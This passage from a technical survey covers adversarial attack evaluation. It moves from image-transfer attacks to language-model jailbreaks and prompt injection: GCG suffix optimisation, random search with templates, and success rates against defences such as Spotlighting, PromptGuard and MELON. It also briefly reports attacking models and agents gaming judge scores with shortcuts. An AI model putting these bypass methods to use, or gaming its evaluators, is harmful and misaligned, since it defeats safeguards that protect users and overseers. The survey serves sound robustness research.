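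Part of the gap comes from counting only the images that fooled the source network. FGSM fools that network on fewer images, which are probably the easier ones and so more likely to fool other networks too. When all 1,000 images are counted, FGSM's average lead over the ordinary iterative attack falls from about 15 percentage points to less than 5. The lead is larger under a stricter test, in which the correct class must drop out of the network's top five guesses. Under that test, FGSM caused 28% error and the iterative attack 17% for the pair in the table.

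Success on the source network can be a poor guide to transfer. In another of their measurements, doubling the budget from 8 to 16 raised the number of examples that fooled the source by less than 1%, but it raised the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%.

Dong and colleagues avoided the counting problem by using 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly and including every one in the results. They also used a budget of 16, with ten steps for the iterative attacks. The last column of the table below gives results for examples computed on three other networks together and tested on Inception v3.

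| Attack | Success on Inception v3 itself | From Inception v3 to Inception v4 | From three networks to Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 72.1% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 87.9% |

With a single surrogate, FGSM transferred better than iterative FGSM for ten of the twelve pairs of ordinary networks. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, transfer from Inception v3 gradually declined. Overfitting may not be the only reason. As in Pang and colleagues' evaluation, their steps were just large enough to add up to the budget, so many pixels may have stopped short of the edge of their range. FGSM moves every pixel the full distance, so its perturbation usually has a larger Euclidean norm under the same ℓ∞ budget.

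The iterative examples that transferred poorly had fooled Inception v3 every time, so an iterative attack can transfer worse than a single-step one even when its optimiser works well. In a direct white-box attack, the attacker searches and tests on the same network, so doing worse with more steps is a sign that the search has failed. This happened on the defended Inception v3, where one step found adversarial examples that more steps missed. A direct attack has also failed if transferred examples fool the target more often than it does, often because the target masks its gradients, as Tramèr and colleagues found.

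### Momentum, input variation and several surrogates

Dong and colleagues' remedy was momentum. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum g of past gradients and follows its sign:

g⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = μ · g⁽ᵗ⁾ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(g⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾) )

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, ‖∇L‖₁, gives every step a similar weight. The constant μ sets how much the attack retains from earlier gradients, and transfer was best near μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. Directions that recur build up in this sum, while those that keep changing sign cancel out. Dong and colleagues argue that this helps the search escape small regions of error specific to the surrogate. Momentum raised the success rate of examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. The attack also won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest, according to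 *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

Input variation changes the picture slightly before each gradient calculation. The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes the picture at random and pads it, much as Xie and colleagues' defence does. The attack then has to find changes that work at many sizes and positions, and such changes are less likely to depend on the details of one network. Wang, Ge and colleagues measured the gain in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of more than 100 transfer attacks. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled twelve other models on an average of 33.1% of images, and adding DIM raised this to 45.6%.

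The third remedy is to attack several surrogates at once. Suppose the two-direction example has three surrogates, each with its own peculiar direction. The average of their margins is a + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 1, and the best attack now divides the budget equally, with 0.5 in each direction. The target's margin is then 0.1, so the attack succeeds even though the attacker still doesn't know which direction is shared.

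Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and tested the resulting examples on a fourth. With iterative FGSM, these examples fooled Inception v3 on 72.1% of images, compared with at most 37.8% for examples optimised on any one of the three. Iterative FGSM also beat FGSM on each of the four networks they held out in turn. This supports the overfitting explanation, since better optimisation helped again once the attack had more models to fit. The result is less consistent under an ℓ2 budget. With six surrogates, the iterative attack beat the single-step one on three of seven held-out networks and lost on the other four. Three of those four had been trained with ensemble adversarial training.

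### Targeted attacks that stopped too soon

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. By 2020 the best results came from methods that train extra models for each target class on large amounts of data. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, report that a much simpler attack can do better. It combines momentum, random resizing and a smoothed gradient, and raises the target class's logit directly. It needs no extra data or training, but it needs many more iterations than researchers usually allowed.

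Earlier work typically stopped targeted attacks after 20 iterations or fewer, as was usual for untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks were still improving at that point. Earlier comparisons had therefore ranked targeted attacks before they had converged, which made simple attacks look nearly useless for targeted transfer. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), the logit attack's success rate for one pair of networks rises from 31.4% after 20 iterations to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. The rate at least doubles between 20 and 300 iterations for all twelve pairs.

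More steps helped here, whereas they had reduced transfer for plain iterative FGSM. Random resizing is a likely reason, because it changes the image the surrogate receives at every step and so makes the attack less prone to overfitting to the surrogate during a long run. Zhao and colleagues found that resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference.

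"On Success and Simplicity: A Second Look at Transferable Targeted Attacks" attributes the logit loss's advantage to the fact that cross-entropy's gradient shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident in the target class. This explanation seems incomplete, because the paper's attack rescales each gradient and then uses only its signs, so a smaller gradient doesn't produce smaller steps. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction, because cross-entropy rewards lowering the other classes' scores as well as raising the target's, while the logit loss rewards only raising the target's.

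Carlini and Wagner's loss, which also uses logits, did consistently worse in these tests. Zhao and colleagues may have used its original form, which is zero once the target class's logit matches the highest of the others. If so, the attack would have stopped just past the surrogate's decision boundary, where examples transfer poorly.

### Newer attacks under the same settings

Wang and colleagues compiled their benchmark because they suspected that many papers had compared new attacks with weak baselines. They gave every untargeted attack a budget of 16/255, and the standard setting was ten iterations with a step of 1.6/255. The targets included seven ordinary networks and five defences. Their published averages also include the surrogate, on which almost every iterative attack succeeds, so the averages in the table below exclude it.

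| Attack | Main addition | Success on the surrogate | Average on twelve other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | single step | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | more steps | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| AI-FGTM | adaptive step sizes | 99.7% | 31.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | gradients from nearby points | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| MEF | search for flat maxima | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | many random transformations | 99.8% | 90.4% |

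FGSM still transfers better than iterative FGSM, by seven percentage points. The six iterative attacks have almost identical success rates on the surrogate, but their transfer rates range from 21.7% to 90.4%.

Newer attacks do not reliably beat older ones under these settings. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks that follow VMI-FGSM in the benchmark's chronological list have a lower overall average than VMI-FGSM, and three of those ten fall below even MI-FGSM. The best recent attacks still far outperform all the early ones.

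The benchmark gives each attack the same number of iterations, but some attacks need much more computation per iteration. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) lists the original papers' settings for several of these attacks. Three of the stronger ones, PGN, SIA and BSR, use 20 sampled or transformed pictures per iteration, so ten iterations take at least 200 gradient calculations, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. Running MI-FGSM for longer might not close the gap, since its transfer rate stayed roughly level when Dong and colleagues varied the number of steps. Even so, the comparison doesn't show how much of the progress comes from better methods and how much from extra computation.

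Some of the benchmark's written conclusions also conflict with its results. Wang and colleagues state that ensemble methods with adaptive weights or adjusted gradients outperform plain averaging. Three of the four methods they cite for this average less than the plain ensemble's 66.8%, and the fourth is ahead by only 0.3 points. They also write that input-transformation attacks designed for targeted use generally beat those designed for untargeted use. However, the strongest targeted design, from *Everywhere Attack* (2025), averages 41.3%, while L2T, an untargeted design, reaches 56.6% when given a target class.

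### A defence tested through a surrogate

Evaluators sometimes use a surrogate even when they have the target's weights, because part of the target isn't differentiable. This happened with the JPEG defence by Das and colleagues. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing defences, also relied on transferred examples.

Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated the JPEG defence on a network with a reverse sigmoid layer, which also makes it harder to get useful gradients. Under a direct attack, which had no usable gradients, robust accuracy was 85%. Das and colleagues had instead run DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, on the undefended network and transferred the resulting examples to the defended one. When Pintor and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy was 74%. They say DeepFool examples transfer poorly because the attack doesn't try to make the network confident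 in the wrong label.

Transferred APGD examples left 51% robust accuracy when optimised with cross-entropy and 70% when optimised with DLR. This fits the same explanation, since cross-entropy rewards confident errors more than DLR does.

Robust accuracy fell to 1% when Pintor and colleagues ran the attack through the defence, using BPDA for the compression and the reverse sigmoid. They also replaced DeepFool with a version of PGD that maximises confidence in the wrong label, so the whole fall from 74% to 1% can't be attributed to BPDA. But the transferred APGD attack with cross-entropy also pushed towards confident errors, and it still left robust accuracy at 51%. Most of the remaining drop, from 51% to 1%, therefore probably came from including the defence in the search. The undefended network was a poor surrogate even though it contained most of the target.

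Attack software can make transfer results even worse. Pintor and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original picture if it finds no adversarial example on the network it is attacking. In a direct attack this makes no difference, because the attack has failed either way. In a transfer attack, the evaluator then tests the target on an unaltered picture, even though one of the altered versions that failed on the surrogate might have fooled the target.

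## Attacks on text, where inputs are discrete

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wording that makes the models comply. This is called a jailbreak when the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model processes for someone else.

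These attacks rarely have a budget like ε, because the attacker doesn't need to stay close to an original text. Evaluators instead limit how many tokens the attacker may add, or require the text to look reasonably natural. They usually report the success rate, the share of requests or tasks on which the attack works.

### Why gradients help less

Attack software represents a token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own place and zeros everywhere else. The gradient with respect to this vector gives an estimate of what happens to the loss when token b replaces token a:

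L(e_b) − L(e_a) ≈ ∇L(e_a) · (e_b − e_a)

FGSM relies on the same kind of linear approximation. On images, PGD makes the approximation more accurate by taking smaller steps. An attack on text can't do that, because no token lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Every replacement changes one entry of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so all replacements are the same size.

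Suppose that tokens are points on a line and that the attacker wants to lower the loss L(u) = 2 − u + 2u². The current token is at 0, where the loss is 2 and the slope is −1. Moving right lowers the loss until u = 0.25, where it is 1.875, but the nearest token on the right is at 1, where the loss is 3. Following the gradient to the next token therefore raises the loss, even though the gradient is exact.

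Some attacks search over mixtures of tokens, where gradient descent works normally, and then convert the result to real tokens. In the example, this search would settle at 0.25, which rounds back to the starting point of 0.

### Test cases with known solutions

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two existing text attacks: ARCA, which replaces tokens one position at a time, and GBDA, which searches through mixtures of tokens. Each could add 30 tokens to a conversation to make the model produce a toxic phrase. On Vicuna, a chat model whose training discouraged such output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

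To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a solution. They took pieces of Wikipedia text whose next token is nearly always the same, as "Obama" follows "Barack". They put many different token sequences in front of each piece, up to a million when there were too many to try them all, and recorded the model's next token each time. They then chose as the target a next token with a probability of about one in a million.

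An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced this target. The eight sets of cases differed in target length and in the number of tokens the attacker controlled, which ranged from 2 to 20. All used GPT-2, an older and smaller model on which brute force was feasible. The table shows the share of cases each attack solved, first when given as many tokens as the known solution and then when given more.

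| Tokens the attack could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% on the test cases by construction. The optimisers missed most of the solutions, so their failure on Vicuna was not evidence that Vicuna was robust. The test results don't show that Vicuna was vulnerable either, because the test cases came from a different model and did not involve harmful content.

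A second experiment suggested that discrete inputs were the obstacle. Carlini and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the pixels of pictures given to four models that accept both pictures and text. The attack produced the chosen toxic output every time on all four models, including versions of Mini GPT-4, which is built on Vicuna. The comparison with text is uneven, because a picture has far more values to change and the researchers set no meaningful limit on the change. They conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed.

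### Greedy coordinate gradient

The next month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a better text attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG adds a suffix to the request and improves the suffix one token at a time. At each step, it uses the gradient to rank the possible replacements at every position and shortlists the most promising. It then draws a random batch from the shortlist, runs the model on each candidate to get its exact loss, and keeps the best.

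Suppose the loss is 2, and the gradient predicts that replacements A, B and C would change it to 1.0, 1.5 and 2.2. The true losses are 3.1, 1.4 and 0.6. With a shortlist of two, GCG tests A and B, rejects A and accepts B. The exact test corrects the gradient's mistake about A, but GCG never tries C, the best of the three.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG typically takes 500 steps, with 512 model queries each, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single-token replacements at each step, so GCG tests fewer than 0.1% of them. It draws these candidates from a shortlist chosen using the gradient. If it drew them from the whole vocabulary instead, it would be a random search, so the gradient helps only to the extent that the shortlist is better than a random sample.

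On Vicuna, GCG produced an exact harmful string chosen in advance in 88% of cases. AutoPrompt, an earlier attack, succeeded in 25%, and GBDA and PEZ, two methods that search through mixtures, succeeded in none. Like GCG, AutoPrompt uses gradients to shortlist candidates, but it picks one position beforehand and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues found GCG much stronger even with the same number of tests per step, so most of its lead came from using the same gradient better.

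Suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on small open models also transferred to commercial ones. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. The researchers suggest that Vicuna was a good surrogate for the GPT models because its training data came from ChatGPT.

### From an opening phrase to a harmful answer

GCG needs a loss it can compute for thousands of candidates, and "the model gives a harmful answer" is not one. Zou and colleagues instead chose an opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request, and minimised

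L = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the phrase. They expected a model that had started this way to carry on with the harmful content. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target, because a request has many possible answers and the attack would be tied to one of them.

As with image classifiers, an attack on text can improve its loss and still fail. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, found that Gemma-7b soon gave the opening phrase a high probability but often refused straight after it. Their strongest attack succeeded on 46% of requests to Gemma-7b and on at least 82% of requests to each of the nine other models. A model may also comply in different words while the loss stays high. REINFORCE-GCG, a later variant, scores whole answers with a classifier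 instead, so its results depend on how good the classifier is.

A low loss can mislead even when the target text is the attacker's actual goal. *Claudini* (2026) reports on AI agents that wrote and tested new attack algorithms. One of the models they attacked, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, labels messages as safe or unsafe, and the target text was the label "safe". Each attack optimised a suffix on one harmful request, and the researchers then tried that suffix on 40 others.

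| Attack | Loss on the training request | Loss on the other requests | Success on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent-designed, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Agent-designed, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

The three published attacks reached the lowest training losses and had the lowest success rates. They had overfitted to one request, much as transfer attacks overfit to one surrogate. The figures for the agents are probably somewhat too high, because each is for the version, out of a run of 100, that had the highest success on the test requests.

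### Random search and the fluency limit

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a simple filter can catch them. Boreiko and colleagues turned this into a limit on the attacker, which plays a role similar to ε. They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, which gives the probability P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) that one token follows another. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is

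PPL = ( ∏ 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) )^(1/7)

The filter rejects a prompt if any window has a perplexity above 38,276, and 99.9% of ordinary text stays below this limit. It stopped almost all attacks by the original versions of GCG and of PRS, a gradient-free random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks to stay within the limit and ran them on ten models with 300 harmful requests. The table gives average success rates.

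| Attack | How it searches | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | random token changes inside a prewritten template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | gradient shortlist, then exact losses | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | genetic search over readable prompts | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | a language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | beam search over likely tokens | 10% | 10% |

GCG did better on average than the three attacks designed to produce fluent text, even under a limit that should favour them. Its lead over AutoDAN was small, and AutoDAN won on four of the ten models. An attack that uses no gradients clearly did best overall.

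This does not mean that random changes are a better guide than gradients, because PRS places the request inside a template that already encourages the model to comply, and GCG had no such template. *Claudini* compares 33 published attacks without their templates, judges and other jailbreaking aids, and gives each the same amount of computation, including the extra computation needed for gradients. The task was to find a 15-token input that makes a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the average loss over five models, where lower is better.

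| Method | Uses gradients | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent-designed attack | yes | 1.85 |
| I-GCG, tuned | yes | 2.51 |
| GCG, tuned | yes | 3.26 |
| GCG | yes | 4.43 |
| LLS (genetic search) | no | 10.51 |
| GBDA | yes | 11.01 |
| PRS | no | 12.33 |

Here GCG did much better than all four gradient-free methods, including PRS. The two results most likely mean that gradients help greatly in choosing tokens, but that a good template matters more than well-chosen tokens when the goal is a jailbreak. This is not certain, because the tasks, models and budgets also differed. Neither comparison ran GCG inside PRS's template, which would be the most direct test.

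*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a fluency filter that measures perplexity with the language model itself. According to Boreiko and colleagues, the low success rates of the adapted attacks in that work made the defence look stronger than it was. Their own adapted PRS reached a 62% success rate on Llama2-7b against this type of filter, the same as against the token-pair filter, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation.

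### Model-written attacks and human testers

The broadest recent test of defences is the one by Nasr and colleagues, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Their attacks came from four families:

- GCG, as the gradient-based attack.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks and its weights change according to how well they score.
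- A search in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates the results from 1 to 10.
- A public competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters are from Gemini-2.5 Pro, and the MELON figure is from Llama-3.3 70B.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
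|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | search | 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | as above | GCG | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | training against known attacks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | training against known attacks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
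| MetaSecAlign | training against known attacks | search | 96% |
| Protect AI | filter | search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | filter | search | 94% |
| Model Armor | filter | search | 90% |
| PIGuard | filter | search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | reinforcement learning | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | reruns the model without the user's request and compares its actions | search | 95% |

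The figure for MELON is for an attacker who knows how the defence works. When the attacker did not know this, the search succeeded 76% of the time. The success rate also depends on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks with no defence and on 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures, but they did not test this.

They call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They attribute the unreliability to the discrete input: the space of possible prompts is vast, small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, and converting a continuous update back into tokens makes the attack brittle. They add that existing automated attacks are slow and need a lot of computation and tuning.

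Their measurements don't test this judgement. They ran GCG against only one of the twelve defences, RPO, where it came within two percentage points of reinforcement learning. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, which is a sensible way to break defences but doesn't show how the attacks rank. GCG also needs a model's weights, which are not public for models such as Gemini-2.5 Pro.

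Nasr and colleagues compared the search with people on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each, while at least one human succeeded on every one. Three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. So the humans' perfect score came partly from having many people try, and a single run of the search was about as good as a skilled individual. Nasr and colleagues note that the search's results vary a lot between runs, so several independent runs would probably have narrowed the gap.

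### Newer token optimisers

The agents in *Claudini* had the code and results of the 33 published attacks, and could repeatedly write and test new versions without human help. Most of their progress came from combining and tuning known methods. The most successful line of attacks, by Claude Opus 4.6, builds on ADC, which starts from mixtures of tokens and gradually forces them towards single tokens. GBDA and PEZ had also used mixtures and failed on Vicuna, so the weakness of the early methods was in how they used mixtures.

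The agents developed these attacks on three small models, using random target tokens. The researchers then tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the larger version of a model trained to resist prompt injection. In each of 50 tasks, the attacker had to make the model output one fixed word. The best versions succeeded every time, while the best published attack succeeded 82% of the time after automated tuning.

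The advantage did not hold on Llama-2-7B, where the agents' two best attacks had average losses of 4.17 and 4.49, slightly worse than the original GCG's 4.15. Automated tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, level with the untuned TAO, which appeared in 2026, but raised ADC's from 4.47 to 6.03. The tuning used only Qwen-2.5-7B. ADC improved on that model but became much worse on Llama-2-7B.

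The ranking therefore depends on the task. When the attacker has the model's weights and wants a fixed output, gradient-guided optimisers were the strongest automated attacks in the equal-compute comparison, and the newest were much stronger than GCG. For jailbreaks in natural language, random search with a good template has beaten GCG by a wide margin. Against defended agents, attacks written by language models worked on most defences, and a large group of human testers did better. None of these studies compares the 2026 optimisers with model-written attacks and human testers on the same tasks.

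Meta-SecAlign-70B is the closest to a target that both attacks share. The agents' optimisers succeeded on 100% of their tasks against it, and Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded on 96% of theirs. These rates are less comparable than they look, because the optimisers had to make the model output a single fixed word, while the search had to make it carry out unauthorised actions with software tools.

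### Unequal budgets and unreliable judges

The two attacks on that model also had very different budgets. *Claudini* allowed 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per attack. By the paper's own formula, running a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, so the budget would cover roughly 70,000 such runs. The search had at most 800 queries and typically needed only 37 to find its first success. However, each of its queries involved a longer exchange, and the search also had to run the language models that wrote and rated the attempts.

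Human effort is even harder to count. In the competition, submissions succeeded at a higher rate against PromptGuard than against the undefended system for five of six models. The filter is unlikely to have made the models easier to attack. The rate probably depended more on who was trying and how often they resubmitted.

Best-of-N jailbreaking, by Hughes and colleagues, makes random changes to a prompt and keeps trying until a judge accepts one of the answers. As with random restarts, a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. *Claudini* lists this method near the bottom, with an average loss of 15.73. But it replaced independent sampling with a search that keeps a change only if it lowers the loss, so we can infer little about the original method from this result.

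Researchers also need a way to judge whether an answer is harmful, and early work often used a list of refusal phrases. Jain and colleagues, following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of them. Under this rule, nonsense counts as a success, and a harmful answer counts as a failure if it includes a listed word such as "illegal".

Later evaluations use language models to judge whether an attack succeeded. Boreiko and colleagues checked several of these judges against 2,000 hand-labelled answers. The judge they used for their main results missed 18% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 4% of other answers as jailbreaks. For LlamaGuard-7B, the figures were 52% and 8%. If these error rates applied equally to every attack, an attack with a true success rate of 80% would score about 66% with the first judge and 40% with LlamaGuard-7B. An attack with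 a true rate of 5% would score about 8% with the first judge and 10% with LlamaGuard-7B. Such errors make strong and weak attacks look more alike, so they can't explain PRS's large lead over GCG.

The errors may not be equal, though, because an attack that uses a judge's score to guide its search can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model found that repeating a string many times raised its score without showing anything about the defence. For this reason, they checked all their reported successes by hand.

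The agents in *Claudini* found a similar shortcut in the random-token task. The input was longer than the target, so GPT-5.5 started its search from an input that already contained the target. This gave a test loss of 0.04, the lowest of any agent on that model. Against Meta-SecAlign, the same method did worse than the best tuned published attack.

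## Errors in comparing one attack with another

A comparison can rank a weaker attack above a stronger one even when both work. This happens when the evaluator tests them on different images, runs faulty code, records the wrong result or gives one attack unsuitable settings. Even projects designed to compare many attacks fairly have run into these problems.

### Success rates from 134 images and from 1,000

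Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, built a platform for comparing attacks and defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They computed adversarial examples on undefended networks and then tried them on defended ones. Two of the attacks, LLC and ILLC, target the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. LLC takes a single gradient step, and ILLC takes many. On a CIFAR-10 network defended with PGD adversarial training, LLC succeeded 39% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%.

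Carlini (2019) showed in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that these two rates are not comparable, because Ling and colleagues tested the defended network only on adversarial examples that had already fooled the undefended one. LLC had fooled the undefended network on 134 of 1,000 images, and ILLC on all 1,000.

| Attack | Images tried on the defended network | Success rate | Images that fooled it |
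|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 | 39% | about 52 |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 16.3% | 163 |

Selecting images this way favours the attack that does worse on the undefended network, as it favoured FGSM in Kurakin and colleagues' transfer tests. It also seems to have affected most of DEEPSEC's comparisons between LLC and ILLC. According to an unfinished draft of Carlini's critique, LLC appeared stronger than ILLC on all but one of the defended networks, often by more than 20 percentage points.

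The counts remove the evidence that LLC is stronger, but they don't prove that ILLC is. DEEPSEC does not report how the defended network labelled the other 866 LLC images. If it mislabelled at least 112 of them, or about 13%, LLC would have more successes than ILLC. This is quite possible, because DEEPSEC measured the defended network's accuracy, so any wrong label counted as a success, even one the network would also have given the clean image. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, who introduced this defence, mislabels about 13% of clean images.

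Both attacks used only the undefended network's gradients, so the comparison also tested transfer. Carlini calls the iterative least-likely-class attack (ILLC) much stronger than LLC. That is reasonable to expect when the attacker runs both directly on the network under test, but ILLC examples had transferred poorly in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments. A fair count might therefore have shown LLC succeeding more often, which would have been a correct result about transfer but not about attack strength in general.

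Carlini also objects that Ling and colleagues measured every attack by every norm, although each attack is designed to keep only one norm small. Suppose one attack changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each and another changes 4 pixels by 0.4 each. The first has the smaller ℓ∞ norm (0.1 against 0.4), and the second has the smaller ℓ2 norm (0.8 against 1.0). Which attack ranks higher depends on the norm, so an evaluator should compare them only under a norm that both were designed to reduce.

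DEEPSEC also reported that an attacker on MNIST did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. An attacker with the larger budget could use less of it, so the extra budget should not hurt. According to the draft, the examples came from FGSM, which always moves each pixel by the full budget, and the defence detected the larger changes more easily. The result therefore compares FGSM at two settings rather than the best an attacker can do within each budget.

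### Faulty code and random variation

Carlini also found that DEEPSEC's own versions of several attacks were too weak. The table compares the success rates reported in DEEPSEC with his results or with those from earlier work.

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's version, on DEEPSEC's MNIST network |
| JSMA, which changes only a few pixels | 76% | 95% | official version in the CleverHans library |
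| Basic iterative method | 75.6% | 100% | earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | earlier work |

The FGSM figures are the most convincing because both attacks ran on the same network. The 100% figures come from earlier work, so a difference between networks could explain part of the gap. If the comparison figures are right, FGSM lost more than half of its successes to the errors, while PGD lost less than a fifth. Such unequal losses can reverse the order of two attacks as well as lower both results.

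When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The reported 30.4% is within one standard deviation of that average, but 66% is almost five above it, so chance doesn't explain the gap between the two versions.

The spread is surprisingly large, since standard FGSM makes no random choices. If each run had used a new random sample of 1,000 images, sampling alone would have given a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Something else must have changed between runs, and Carlini does not say what. If another attack varied as much, the difference between single runs of the two would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so a gap would have to be at least roughly 19 points to be clearly more than chance. DEEPSEC gave no error bars, and Carlini concludes that many of its pairwise comparisons would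 not be statistically significant.

Carlini also presented the critique as a poster at the conference where Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC. Their code page doesn't mention the critique. The code last changed on 21 May 2019, within days of the critique's release, according to the *DEEPSEC* entry on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Ling and colleagues may have replied elsewhere.

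### An adversarial example found and then lost

Even with correct gradients and enough steps, a program that returns only the last picture reports a failure if PGD found an adversarial example and then moved off it. This happens in the alternating run in the one-dimensional example.

Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Their findings date from 2022, and later versions may have fixed the error.

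The error can reverse a comparison because it affects only attacks with more than one step. Suppose FGSM fools a network on 50 of 100 images, while PGD finds adversarial examples for 70 but then moves away from them on 25 of those. Counting only the final images gives PGD 45 successes, so FGSM appears stronger. Pintor and colleagues measured drops in success rate of about this size on the k-winners-take-all network and the random input transformations.

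The error had no effect on their two control networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained, because PGD converged smoothly on both and ended on an adversarial example whenever it had found one. The error therefore does most harm when the loss surface is noisy or the network is random, which is also when a defence is most likely to look more robust than it is. Pintor and colleagues also found the error outside images, in an attack on a Windows malware detector called MalConv. There, 12% of the samples were hidden successes.

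One remedy is to wrap the attack in code that saves the best result so far. A higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label, so the code should first look for images that the network misclassified, then choose the one with the highest loss.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' original developers. It tested all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. It reports a total of 815 experiments, although the tests described here add up to only 650.

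AttackBench limited each attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image. An ordinary PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, so PGD could take about 1,000 steps. A limit on iterations would have been less fair, because some attacks compute several gradients in each iteration. After an attack reached the limit, AttackBench gave it only zero gradients and the correct label, so it could finish but not improve. AttackBench also kept the best adversarial example from the whole run, which avoids the error of judging an attack by its last point.

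The benchmark records the smallest change with which each attack fools the network on each image. From these values it draws a curve of robust accuracy, R(ε), at every budget ε. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller:

A = ∫₀^ε₀ R(ε) dε

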